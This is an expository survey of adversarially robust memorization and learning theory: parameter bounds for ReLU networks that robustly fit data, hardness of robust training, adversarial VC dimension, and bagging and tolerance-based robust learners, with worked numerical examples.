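Robust memorization requires a single architecture that, for any m labelled points in n dimensions, has some choice of weights with zero robust training error. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) describes the budget δ by the robustness ratio ρ, which is δ divided by half the separation. Rescaling the data changes δ and the separation by the same factor, so only their ratio matters. Half the separation is the critical budget, so ρ runs from 0 to 1. At δ = ¾, the three points have ρ = ¾ under the max norm.

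### Memorizing without an adversary

Ordinary memorization of m points can take as few as about √m parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes such a construction, building on earlier work by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir. The first layer projects the points onto a line and spreads them out so that each has a different whole-number part. The construction then splits the points into about √m blocks of √m points and stores two long integers per block. The first contains the whole-number parts of the block's points in binary, one after another, and the second contains their labels in the same order.

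Suppose a block contains the numbers 5 and 2, with labels 1 and 0. Its two integers, in binary, are 101010 for the numbers and 10 for the labels. Given the input 2, the network finds the block, reads 101 (5), then reads 010 (2), and outputs the label in the second position, 0. Finding the right block and reading through it each take about √m parameters.

Networks with P parameters have VC dimension at most of order P², so no architecture can memorize every set of m points with far fewer than √m parameters. A network with only about √m parameters would need very precise weights. Since m arbitrary binary labels contain m bits of information, each weight would have to store about √m bits. For 60,000 points, that is about 245 bits per weight, while networks in practice usually use 32 or fewer.

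The points must also be reasonably far apart. Suppose all points lie in a ball of radius 1 and any two are at least s apart. For a fixed number of labels, Yang and Yang's construction works with width W and depth L when W²L² is of order m·log(1/s). They prove that W²L² must be at least of order m/log(1/s). They also cite a 2026 result by Siegel that order m parameters are necessary if s can be exponentially small in m.

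### How the number of parameters grows with ρ

The lookup is fragile, because a small move along the line can change an input's whole number and therefore its label. The table shows how many parameters robust memorization takes under the Euclidean norm. It leaves out constants, logarithms and a term of order n for the weights applied to the input.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Enough for every data set | Necessary for some data set |
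|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5m√n) | √m | √m |
| From there to 1/(5√n) | m | √m |
| From there to 1 | m·n²·ρ⁴ | ρ²·n·min(m, n) + √m·min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √n) |

In the first range, robust memorization takes no more capacity than ordinary memorization. But that range is tiny, ending at a ρ of about 10⁻⁷ for 60,000 points with 784 coordinates.

The m in the second row is Kim and colleagues' parameter count for a construction in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025). Kim and colleagues also have a smaller bound for this range, m·n^(1/4)·√ρ, which falls from m to √m as ρ decreases, but their network only guarantees that a random point in each ball gets the right label with probability above 1 − η, for any chosen η > 0. This does not guarantee zero robust training error, because an adversary needs just one wrong point in a ball. The same number of parameters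 would be enough for zero error if some units could jump from 0 to 1, which ReLU units cannot do. It is not known whether pure ReLU networks need more than about √m parameters for zero error in this range.

In the third range, robust memorization provably needs more parameters than ordinary memorization once ρ is large enough. For 60,000 points with 784 coordinates, ignoring constants, this happens at a ρ of about 0.04. At ρ = ½ the lower bound is about 150,000 parameters and the upper bound about 2.3 billion. If weights equal to zero do not count as parameters, the upper bound drops to m·n·ρ², or about 12 million, but the lower bound also drops, to about 280. Kim and colleagues report that the bounds match up to logarithms for every ρ when n is at least comparable to m.

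### Why the first layer must be wide

The term ρ²·n·min(m, n) comes from a data set in which the origin has label − and the n unit vectors e₁, …, eₙ have label +. The separation is 1, so δ = ρ/2.

Suppose the first hidden layer has k units with weight matrix W. If a point x in a positive ball and a point x′ in the negative ball satisfy Wx = Wx′, the network gives both the same output and so misclassifies one of them. The differences x − x′ fill the ball of radius 2δ = ρ around each eⱼ. Every vector v with Wv = 0 must therefore be at least ρ away from every eⱼ.

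These vectors v form a subspace of dimension at least n − k. The squared distances from the n unit vectors to a subspace of dimension n − k add up to k, so one of them is at most k/n. Hence ρ² ≤ k/n, and the layer needs at least ρ²n units. With 100 coordinates, it needs at least 25 units at ρ = ½ and 81 at ρ = 0.9. Each unit has n weights, which gives the term in the table.

For k = 1, the bound is ρ ≤ 1/√n. This agrees with the margin condition for halfspaces, because the convex hull of the unit vectors is 1/√n from the origin.

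Under the max norm, the same data require n units at every ρ above ½. With fewer units, some non-zero v has Wv = 0. We can scale v so that, for some j, its j-th coordinate is 1 and no coordinate is larger in absolute value. Then v/2 differs from eⱼ by at most ½ in every coordinate, which is less than ρ.

The other term in the lower bound comes from the VC dimension. To make a network label e₁, e₂ and e₃ as +, − and +, we can place a positive training example at (1, −1, 1) and a negative one at (−1, 1, −1). The examples are 2√3 apart, and each unit vector is √2 from the example with its intended label. At ρ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, the balls around the examples just reach the unit vectors. Since the network's output is continuous, a robust fit to the two examples then gives all three unit vectors their intended labels. Examples with other sign patterns produce the other labellings.

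At larger ρ, two examples can determine the labels of about 1/(1 − ρ²) points, up to n. An architecture that robustly memorizes m points can therefore label about m/(2(1 − ρ²)) points in every possible way. Since an architecture with P parameters has VC dimension at most of order P², it needs at least on the order of √(m/(1 − ρ²)) parameters to do this.

### From lookup to comparison

Kim and colleagues' constructions first project the data to k coordinates. The projection never increases a distance, so the balls do not grow, but distances between points shrink to about √(k/n) times their original size. The projected balls remain disjoint if ρ is at most 0.4·√(k/n).

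For very small ρ, a k of order log m is enough. The network divides the projected space into a grid of numbered cells and uses the √m method to look up the label for each cell number. Because ReLU networks are continuous, the cell number cannot jump at a cell wall and is unreliable in a thin band around it, so the grid must be positioned to keep every ball clear of the walls. In each coordinate, a ball rules out a fraction of the possible positions roughly equal to its diameter divided by the cell width. With m balls, a suitable position exists if each ball rules out less than 1/m of the positions. This condition gives the limit of order 1/(m√n) on ρ.

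For larger ρ, k must be of order ρ²n to keep the projected balls apart. The network compares the input with each training example in turn, using about m layers of width k. Each layer has order k² weights, so the network has order m·n²·ρ⁴ weights in total.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, write out a network of this comparing kind for the max norm. Let s be the separation, and let the labels be positive whole numbers. For each training example (xᵢ, yᵢ), the network computes

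Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢ/(s − 2δ) · Σⱼ max(0, |xⱼ − xᵢⱼ| − δ),

where xᵢⱼ is the j-th coordinate of xᵢ, and outputs the largest of 0 and all the Eᵢ. If x is in the ball around xᵢ, the sum is zero and Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ. If x is in the ball around an example with a different label, it differs from xᵢ by at least s − δ in some coordinate. The sum is then at least s − 2δ, so Eᵢ(x) is at most zero.

For the three points, let δ = ¾ and replace the labels − and + with 1 and 2. The point (1.25, 0.75) is a corner of the square around (2, 0), so that example contributes 2. The negative example at (0, 1) contributes 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, and the one at (−2, 0) contributes −8. The output is 2, as required.

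This network works at every budget below half the separation. It has width 3n + 1, depth 2m + 1 and (m − 1)(12n + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters, and an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time. Its slopes grow without limit as δ approaches half the separation. For two labels, Yu and colleagues give another network that avoids this growth, with order m·n·log n non-zero parameters. They report that the 2022 construction by Li and co-authors handled only two labels and budgets below a quarter of the separation. Li and co-authors also proved that order √(mn) parameters are necessary when ρ is close enough to 1, and Kim and colleagues showed that this holds for ρ ≥ √(1 − 1/n).

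### Narrow networks

Egosi and colleagues ask how narrow a network can be if its depth is unlimited. Under the Euclidean norm, networks of width k can robustly memorize any m points with separation s if

δ/s ≤ (0.076/√n) · m^(−2/(k − 6)),

for k from 7 to n + 5. For k < n, they also prove that some data set defeats every network of width k if δ/s > 2,416 · m^(−2/k).

At a fixed width, the budget must therefore shrink as m grows. A width of order log m removes this dependence, but the factor 1/√n remains. Narrow networks that use √m parameters for ordinary memorization, such as the width-12 network of Vardi and co-authors, thus cannot stay robust as data sets grow.

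The large constant makes the lower bound weak for realistic data sets. Robustness is possible only when δ/s is below ½, so for width 12 the bound has no effect until the data set has more than 10²² points. The first-layer bound of Kim and colleagues is much stronger at large ρ. At ρ = ½, it requires 196 units for 784 coordinates.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the number of parameters to a different kind of robustness. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the steepest slope of a function f anywhere. Suppose the inputs are spread out in n dimensions, for example uniformly on a sphere of radius 1, and the labels contain random noise with variance τ². With high probability, every f in a class with P parameters of moderate size whose mean squared error on m training examples is at most τ² − ε satisfies

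Lip(f) ≥ c · ε · √(mn/P)

for some constant c, up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the noise with a bounded slope therefore takes about mn parameters.

The law does not imply a lower bound for robust memorization, because a function can be constant on the balls and steep between them. For instance, a negative example could be at 0 and a positive one at 1, with δ = 0.49. A function that equals −1 up to 0.49, rises linearly to +1 at 0.51 and stays there has a slope of 100 between the balls, but its robust training error is zero.

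Conversely, a function that takes the values ±1 at the training points and whose slope never exceeds L is robust at every budget below 1/L. Lower bounds for robust memorization therefore limit how smooth a small network can be on some data sets. These bounds concern the worst data set of a given size, whereas the law holds for almost every noisy sample. Without noise there may be no such limit on smoothness, since a smooth function that generated the labels fits them perfectly.

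More recently, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) also shows that fitting noise can harm robustness. It proves that when the true regression function is smooth, fitting every training label exactly can make the error under perturbation much larger than the best achievable, whatever method produces the fit.

### The complexity of finding the weights

The network of Yu and colleagues is easy to construct because its size grows with the data. Finding robust weights can be hard when the architecture is small and fixed in advance. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can fit a training set robustly under the max norm. The proof uses a variant of the satisfiability problem in which negating every variable never changes whether a formula is satisfiable. They leave open whether the result extends to general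 architectures.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares attacking a ReLU network with training one robustly. Attacking is NP-hard, but checking a successful attack only requires running the network on the perturbed input. Robust training means deciding whether any weights give every perturbed input the right label. Even checking a given set of weights requires ruling out every attack.

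Questions of the form "does there exist x such that for all y" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even with a single training example. A classifier that always outputs that example's label is robust on it, so the hard cases must involve families of networks that cannot represent this constant classifier. The result therefore does not rule out fast robust training for architectures with enough spare capacity.

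### Adversarial training of very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training succeeds if the network is wide enough. In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output, so training can stay close to the random initial weights. Near those weights, the output is almost linear in the weights and the loss is almost convex.

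At each step, an attack perturbs the training inputs and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Standard results on online learning imply that the loss against these attacks approaches the lowest robust loss achievable with weights near the starting point. Gao and colleagues show that this lowest loss is close to zero.

Their proof needs a width exponential in n and an activation function that practitioners do not use. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence to low robust training loss for ReLU networks of polynomial width, provided the training points are well separated. The main step shows that a ReLU network can approximate a step function without moving far from its initial weights. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) gives a guarantee for two-layer networks of any width,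 but assumes linearly separable data.

Gao and colleagues' guarantee covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds. It extends to the true robust loss only if the attack always finds the worst perturbation, and finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

The average worst-case loss also has to be very low to guarantee zero robust training error. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, an example with a robust mistake has a worst-case loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. With m training examples, an average below 0.69/m therefore rules out any mistakes. For 50,000 examples, that threshold is about 0.000014.

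### The semidefinite check for two-layer networks

Awasthi and colleagues extend their semidefinite attack from degree-2 PTFs to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such methods apply because quadratic conditions can describe each hidden unit. For a unit with input t, the output a = max(0, t) is the only number that satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ t and a(a − t) = 0. The adversary's problem then becomes a quadratic problem with one extra unknown per hidden unit, and replacing numbers with vectors again gives a semidefinite program. As with PTFs, its solution either proves the network robust on an example or guides the search for an adversarial example. Awasthi and colleagues compare their attack with a leading gradient-based attack on MNIST.

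For PTFs, a check of this kind was enough to build a learning algorithm, because the robust coefficients form a convex set that the ellipsoid method can search. But a two-layer network's output is not linear in its weights, and its robust weights need not form a convex set.

The set of weights that make a neural network robust need not be convex. For example, the network max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − 1 is robust on the three points, and its two hidden units have input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives input weights −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged, so those weights are robust too. Averaging the two choices gives input weights 0 and 0, and that network outputs −1 everywhere, which is wrong on both positive points. An adversarial example for the current weights therefore need not give a cut that keeps all the robust weights on one side.

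If the first layer is fixed and only the last layer is trained, the output is linear in the trained weights, so the weights that give zero robust training error again form a convex set. But this set is empty unless the fixed layer already contains suitable units.

### Training error in practice

Most published results give robust accuracy on test images rather than training images. In 2020, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 0.031 and measured a robust training error of roughly 6.5 percent. Their attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss and then moves the image back within that budget. The true robust training error may be higher, because this attack can miss adversarial examples.

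A perfect robust fit exists at this budget, because the budget is below 0.106, half the separation of the CIFAR-10 training set. The network of Yu and colleagues would achieve it with about 1.84 billion non-zero parameters and more than 100,000 layers. At the corresponding ρ of 0.29, some data set of this size requires at least 263 first-layer units, or about 0.8 million weights, by the bound of Kim and colleagues. Networks in adversarial training experiments on CIFAR-10 often have tens of millions of parameters, which is between these two parameter counts. The theory therefore does not settle whether the remaining error comes from too small a network or from training that fails to find robust weights.

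## What zero robust training error says about new data

Some learners, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, can fit even random labels robustly. A robust fit is therefore evidence about new data only if it comes from a class too limited to fit arbitrary labels. A finite VC dimension is a strong enough limit for ordinary error but not for robust error, at least if the learner has to output a function from the class.

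### From the training set to new examples

The earlier argument about the 2¹²⁸ candidate keys also applies to any finite class. A function with robust error above ε has a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ of making no robust mistake on m random examples. For large enough m, the sum of these probabilities over the whole class is very small, so any function in the class with zero robust training error is almost certainly robust on at least a 1 − ε share of new examples. Such arguments rely on uniform convergence, which means that the training errors of all functions in the class are simultaneously close to their expected errors.

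For an infinite class, we can count the distinct lists of losses that its functions produce, instead of the functions themselves. On m examples, each function produces a list of m robust losses, each zero or one. The adversarial VC dimension, D, is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class produces every possible list. Awasthi and colleagues credit Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal with introducing it in 2018. By Sauer's lemma, the class produces at most (em/D)ᴰ lists on m ≥ D examples, where e is about 2.718. This bound grows like a power of m, while (1 − ε)ᵐ shrinks exponentially. If D is finite and the data are realizable, robust ERM therefore reaches a robust error of ε with on the order of (D/ε)·log(1/ε) examples.

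Without an adversary, D equals the ordinary VC dimension, d, because the loss on an example depends only on the label of one point. An adversary makes the loss depend on the labels throughout a ball, and d does not limit the combinations of balls in which the functions of a class can make mistakes.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues prove this with a class of VC dimension at most 1. They start with 3m training points, all labeled +, whose balls do not overlap. For every choice of m balls, the class has one function that outputs + everywhere except at one private point in each chosen ball. No two functions share a private point, and no private point is a training point.

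For m = 2, we can place the six points at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a line and let δ = 1. The class has 15 functions, one for each pair of points, numbered 1 to 15. Function k outputs − at k/16 to the right of each point in its pair, and + everywhere else. It makes a robust mistake on those two points and is robust on the other four.

The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If one of the points is not private to any function, it always gets +. If both are private to the same function, they always get the same label. If they are private to different functions, no function outputs − on both.

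If we allow functions to spoil any number of balls, not just m, every subset of the 3m points is the set of robust mistakes of some function. This larger class therefore has an adversarial VC dimension of at least 3m, although its VC dimension is still at most 1.

The data come from a uniform distribution on 2m of the 3m points. One function in the class spoils exactly the other m points, so it has zero robust error on this distribution. The learner sees m examples and does not know which of the remaining points belong to the distribution. A proper learner must output a function that spoils m points, so the best it can do is choose them from the points it has not seen.

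In the example with six points, suppose the learner sees 0 and 10. Six functions spoil neither point and so have zero robust training error. Each spoils two of the points 20, 30, 40 and 50, and two of these four belong to the distribution. If every pair is equally likely to be the two in the distribution, each function spoils one point of the distribution on average, so its average robust error is ¼.

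The same calculation for general m shows that every proper learner has an average robust error of at least ¼ on some distribution of this kind. Since the error never exceeds 1, it is above ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. All these functions have zero ordinary error, because they label every unperturbed point correctly.

For a fixed m, more examples would solve the problem by showing the learner all 2m points. Montasser and colleagues rule this out by combining the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each m has its own group of 3m points, and the functions built for one group output − on the training points of all other groups, so they are useless there. No function outputs + on two training points from different groups, and checking the other kinds of pairs shows that the VC dimension is still at most 1. For any number of examples, the learner now fails on some distribution, even though a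 function in the class has zero robust error on it.

An improper learner easily succeeds on these distributions because it can output the function that labels every point +. This function is robust on every point but is not in the class.

### Halfspaces and PTFs

Halfspaces do not behave like this class. Leaving ties aside, we can write their margin condition, y(w·x + b) > δ‖w‖⋆, as

w·(yx) + b·y − δ‖w‖⋆·1 > 0.

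The left side is linear in the n + 2 numbers in yx, y and 1. The robust losses therefore behave like those of a halfspace through the origin in n + 2 dimensions, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most n + 2. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved that it is exactly n + 1, the ordinary VC dimension of halfspaces. A halfspace with zero robust training error on enough examples is therefore also robust on most new examples.

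Awasthi and colleagues take their bound for PTFs from this theorem. Since a PTF is a halfspace in the monomials, they use the VC dimension of PTFs, Δ, as the adversarial one. With probability at least 1 − η, the robust training error of every PTF in the class then differs from its robust error on the distribution by at most

2√(2Δ·log m / m) + √(log(1/η) / 2m).

The halfspace theorem does not directly cover this case because it assumes an adversary with the same norm ball around every input, and the monomials map balls of equal size to sets of different shapes. In one dimension with δ = 1, the square of the input ranges from 0 to 1 in the ball around 0, and from 81 to 121 in the ball around 10. The largest drop in score the adversary can force also depends on x, so no single number can replace δ‖w‖⋆.

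A weaker bound follows from quantifier elimination, a method from real algebra. A PTF makes a robust mistake on (x, y) when it gives some z in the ball around x a label other than y. Quantifier elimination turns this condition on the coefficients and z into polynomial inequalities in the coefficients alone. The number and degree of these inequalities can be exponentially large, but the bound on the adversarial VC dimension depends on both only through their logarithms. For PTFs of fixed degree with k coefficients, standard results bound the adversarial VC dimension by order n·k²·log n. At degree 2, k is about n²/2, so the bound is of order n⁵ log n, compared with n² for the borrowed bound.

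The main conclusion of Awasthi and colleagues still holds after this change, because their definition of robust learning allows any polynomial number of examples. A PTF of fixed degree with zero robust training error on enough examples is robust on most new ones. But in practice, the required number is very large. For degree-2 PTFs on 784-pixel images, even the borrowed bound requires about 5.5 billion examples to bring the difference below 0.1.

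### A vote among robust fits

For the class with private points, the adversarial VC dimension is infinite, and no analysis of robust ERM can give a guarantee for new data. But a majority vote among any three different functions from the example with six points outputs + everywhere, because each function fails only at its own private points and no two functions share one.

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues showed that a vote among classifiers can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets are. Their learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong. In the realizable case, it needs on the order of d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, d*, is the size of the largest set of functions in the class to which the points can give every combination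 of outputs. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so the bound was exponential in d for some classes.

Two papers removed the factor d* in 2026. In August, Montasser showed that bagging, a much older method of voting, robustly learns any such class from order d/ε examples. His algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random from the first t training examples, with repetition allowed.
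3. Run robust ERM on them to get one classifier.
4. Repeat these steps, then output the majority vote of all the classifiers.

With probability at least 1 − η, the vote has a robust error of order (d + log(1/η))/m. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September with a different way of drawing subsamples. No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because U(x) = {x} is ordinary learning, which already needs this many examples. When the data are not realizable, Hanneke and Shaeiri's method needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best robust error in the class, as in ordinary learning.

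The rate applies to the worst choice of perturbation sets, and some adversaries make learning easier. For example, suppose the class contains all functions, so d is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Then only a constant function can have zero robust error, and a single example determines which constant function it is.

### Why the vote makes at most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri run robust ERM on every subset A of the m training examples, which gives 2ᵐ functions h_A. Their classifier outputs the majority label among these functions. They call the method binomial bagging because tossing a fair coin for each example to decide whether it goes in A gives every subset the same chance.

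The vote's error on new data can be estimated by removing one example i from a robustly realizable training set of m examples, training the vote on the other m − 1, and checking whether it makes a robust mistake on example i. It provably does so for at most 60d of the m choices of i. Since the vote was not trained on example i, that example is as good as a new one, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m.

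Let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails after their removal. For each of these, let zᵢ be a point in U(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels. The proof then counts subsets in two ways.

Of the 2^(m−1) subsets that leave out example i, at least half give a function that mislabels zᵢ. These make up at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ subsets. This holds for each of the q points, so the functions h_A are wrong on at least q/4 of the points on average. No function can be wrong on more than q points, so at least 1/16 of all subsets must give a function that is wrong on q/5 or more. If fewer did, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

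The q points are fixed and the class has VC dimension d, so by Sauer's lemma its functions can make at most M = (eq/d)ᵈ different patterns of mistakes on those points when q ≥ d. At least one pattern with q/5 or more mistakes must therefore come from at least 2ᵐ/(16M) subsets.

At this step the proof uses zero robust training error. If A contains example i, then h_A is robust on that example and labels zᵢ correctly, because zᵢ is in U(xᵢ). A function that mislabels zᵢ must come from a subset without example i. All subsets that produce the pattern therefore lack the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

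2ᵐ/(16M) ≤ 2^(m − q/5), and therefore 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It fails for every d ≥ 1 whenever q ≥ 60d.

This argument does not use the adversarial VC dimension. When the vote is wrong at a point, at least half of the voting functions are wrong there, so the proof only has to consider q fixed points, where the ordinary VC dimension applies. A single robust ERM is also wrong at particular points, but these can change with the training sample, as the private points do.

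The 60d/m bound applies to the error averaged over training sets. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then output the majority of these votes. If the final classifier makes a robust mistake on an example, at least half of the separate votes do too, so its robust error is at most twice their average robust error.

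### What the vote costs

Voting over all subsets of just 100 examples would take about 10³⁰ runs of robust ERM, but sampling subsets at random makes the method feasible. If the number of random subsets is on the order of d*, the share of functions that output + is close to the share over all subsets, at every input simultaneously. This follows from uniform convergence with the roles of points and functions exchanged. The table compares the methods in the realizable case, omitting constants and the dependence on η.

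| Method | Examples needed | Runs of robust ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, Montasser and colleagues | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | mᵈ |
| Bagging, Montasser | d/ε | d* |
| Binomial bagging over all subsets, Hanneke and Shaeiri | d/ε | up to 2ᵐ |
| Binomial bagging with random subsets, Hanneke and Shaeiri | d/ε | m·(d* + log m) |

The runs of either kind of bagging are independent, so they can be split across many computers, but boosting has to train its classifiers one after another.

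Montasser also proves that learners that access the class only through robust ERM cannot avoid the dependence on d*. For every d, he constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least ⅓, however many examples it has. At d = 10, for example, 2,046 calls are not enough.

In his construction, whenever a learner has collected fewer than d* functions, there are two points with opposite correct labels to which each of these functions gives the same label. Because the class is arranged at random, the learner cannot tell which point should get which label in parts of the input space it has not seen. The adversary moves each example to the point whose correct label matches the example's, so any way of combining the collected functions is wrong about half the time. Ordinary learning has no such requirement,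 since a vote among three ERMs is enough for the optimal rate.

The vote is usually not a function from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri show when a learner can convert it into one. They use the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of functions from the class, some function in the class agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than a 1/k share of the collection disagrees. If k is finite, a proper learner needs only order k·d·log k/ε examples. The projection number is infinite for the class with private points, because a large collection of functions from one group outputs + almost unanimously in each of that group's balls, but no function in the class outputs + throughout all of them.

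Both algorithms also assume that each run of robust ERM succeeds. For halfspaces, the linear program solves robust ERM quickly, and d* is about n. For degree-2 PTFs under the max norm, solving robust ERM even once at the full budget is NP-hard.

At a smaller budget, bagging does give a fast learner for degree-2 PTFs. The two proofs require only that each voting function belong to the class and be robust on its own subsample. If the data are realizable at δ, the semidefinite program for PTFs finds such a function at budget δ/γ, with γ of order √log n, so the bagging theorem applies with balls of radius δ/γ. The dual VC dimension is at most the number of coefficients, because swapping the roles of points and coefficients again gives halfspaces. Order n²/ε examples and order n² runs of the semidefinite program therefore suffice, and the result does not depend on the adversarial VC dimension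 of PTFs. However, the learner outputs a vote among PTFs, so it does not meet the definition of γ-approximate robust learning, which requires a single PTF.

The constants also limit what the theorem guarantees on real data sets. For halfspaces on images of 784 pixels, d is 785, and with 60,000 training examples the bound 60d/m is about 0.79. The bound is even weaker for current large neural networks, whose VC dimension can far exceed the number of training images.

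### Learning with tolerance

Learning with tolerance τ is another way around the failure of robust ERM. The learner has to be robust at budget δ, but we compare it with the best function in the class at the larger budget (1 + τ)δ. The data are realizable in this sense if some function in the class has zero robust error at the larger budget.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a learner that runs robust ERM only once. The learner finds a function h in the class with zero robust training error at budget (1 + τ)δ. It then smooths h by giving each input z h's majority label in the ball of radius τδ around z.

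Smoothing removes isolated mistakes. If the smoothed classifier mislabels a point z within δ of a training or test input x, then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + τ)δ around x, so h is wrong on at least a fraction ½·(τ/(1 + τ))ⁿ of the larger ball. Smoothing therefore erases private points, because they have no volume.

Uniform convergence works again when every mistake has a minimum volume. Because the class has finite VC dimension d, each larger ball contains k check points such that any function in the class that is wrong on at least that much volume in the ball is wrong on at least one of them. For m examples there are mk check points, which the class can label in at most (emk/d)ᵈ ways, so it can produce all 2ᵐ lists of losses only if m is at most of order d·log k. The learner does not have to find the check points, because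 they appear only in the proof.

The number of examples needed is of order

(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/τ)) + log(1/η)) / ε, up to logarithmic factors.

For n = 784 and τ = 0.1, the term n·log(1 + 1/τ) is about 1,880. Montasser points out that bagging needs no tolerance and avoids this factor. However, it takes more runs of robust ERM and outputs a vote. Ashtiani and colleagues call their learner "almost proper" because its output is a slightly smoothed member of the class.

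Tolerance alone does not guarantee that plain robust ERM generalizes. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper learner even when the data are realizable at the larger budget. The construction with private points shows how this can happen. If we space the training points far enough apart and keep the private points within δ of them, each function is robust at the larger budget on every point it does not spoil, but a proper learner still has to guess which points to spoil.

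Earlier work by Bhattacharjee and co-authors avoided this problem by making further assumptions about the class, such as regularity. One such condition is that a function that mislabels a point also mislabels a whole ball of radius τδ/2 containing it. If the point is within δ of x, the whole ball is within (1 + τ)δ of x. Every mistake then has a minimum volume without smoothing, so plain robust ERM at the larger budget is enough. Halfspaces meet the condition because every point in a halfspace lies in a ball of any given size inside it. Degree-2 PTFs do not meet it in general, since sgn(x₁² − 0.0001), for example, outputs − only on a strip of width 0.02, where no wider ball fits.

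A variant of the method replaces smoothing with a grid. The learner fits a function to the grid points in each ball of radius (1 + τ)δ, then gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. Each training example contributes finitely many conditions, so fitting a PTF to realizable data becomes a linear program. Under the max norm, with τ = ½ and a grid spacing of δ, each ball contains at most 16 grid points in the plane, but at least 3⁷⁸⁴ for images with 784 coordinates. Tolerance therefore makes robust fitting easy in a few dimensions but doesn't solve the computational problem for images.

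### Training error and test error in practice

Neural networks often have a much larger robust error on new data than on their training data. In a 2018 paper, Schmidt and co-authors observed such gaps even when the ordinary training and test errors were similar. They also proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. For a family of problems with two Gaussian classes in n dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough for low ordinary error, but low robust error requires at least order √n/log n examples.

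For example, suppose inputs have n = 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 1 on positive inputs and −1 on negative inputs, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. The adversary has a max-norm budget of ½. The halfspace that checks the sign of the sum of all coordinates is almost perfectly robust. On a positive input, the sum has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 500, and the adversary can lower it by at most 5,000.

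Suppose a learner sees one example (x, y) and outputs the halfspace with weights w = yx. Its average score on a new example is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its ordinary error is roughly 1 in 20,000. But the absolute weights sum to about 40,700, because most of each weight is noise. The adversary can lower the score by half of this sum, about 20,300, which is enough to make the classifier wrong on almost every new example.

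The same halfspace has zero robust training error. Its score on the training example is about 260,000, because the noise in the weights matches the noise in that example exactly. Averaging yx over ten examples cancels enough of the noise to bring the robust error on new data below 1 percent.

This does not contradict the bagging theorems, which compare robust and ordinary learning on the hardest distributions for each, because the Gaussian problem is unusually easy for ordinary learning. Halfspaces with 10,000 coordinates have a VC dimension of 10,001, so the guarantee of at most 60d/m falls below 1 only with more than 600,000 examples.

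In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described a related effect called robust overfitting. Hanneke and Shaeiri recount that continued adversarial training can lower the robust training loss while robust performance on new data gets worse. A lower robust training loss is therefore an unreliable sign of progress, and when to stop training has to be decided using examples the network has not trained on.

The class with private points shows that robust ERM can fail for a reason that more data does not remove, but it is not known whether neural networks fail for the same reason. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any network architecture of practical interest has such a gap between proper and improper learning. Limited data can also cause a gap between robust training error and robust test error, as in the Gaussian example.

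Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether voting among adversarially trained networks reduces robust overfitting. Their theorem does not guarantee this, because the proof requires every voting function to be robust on its whole subsample, and adversarial training does not ensure that.
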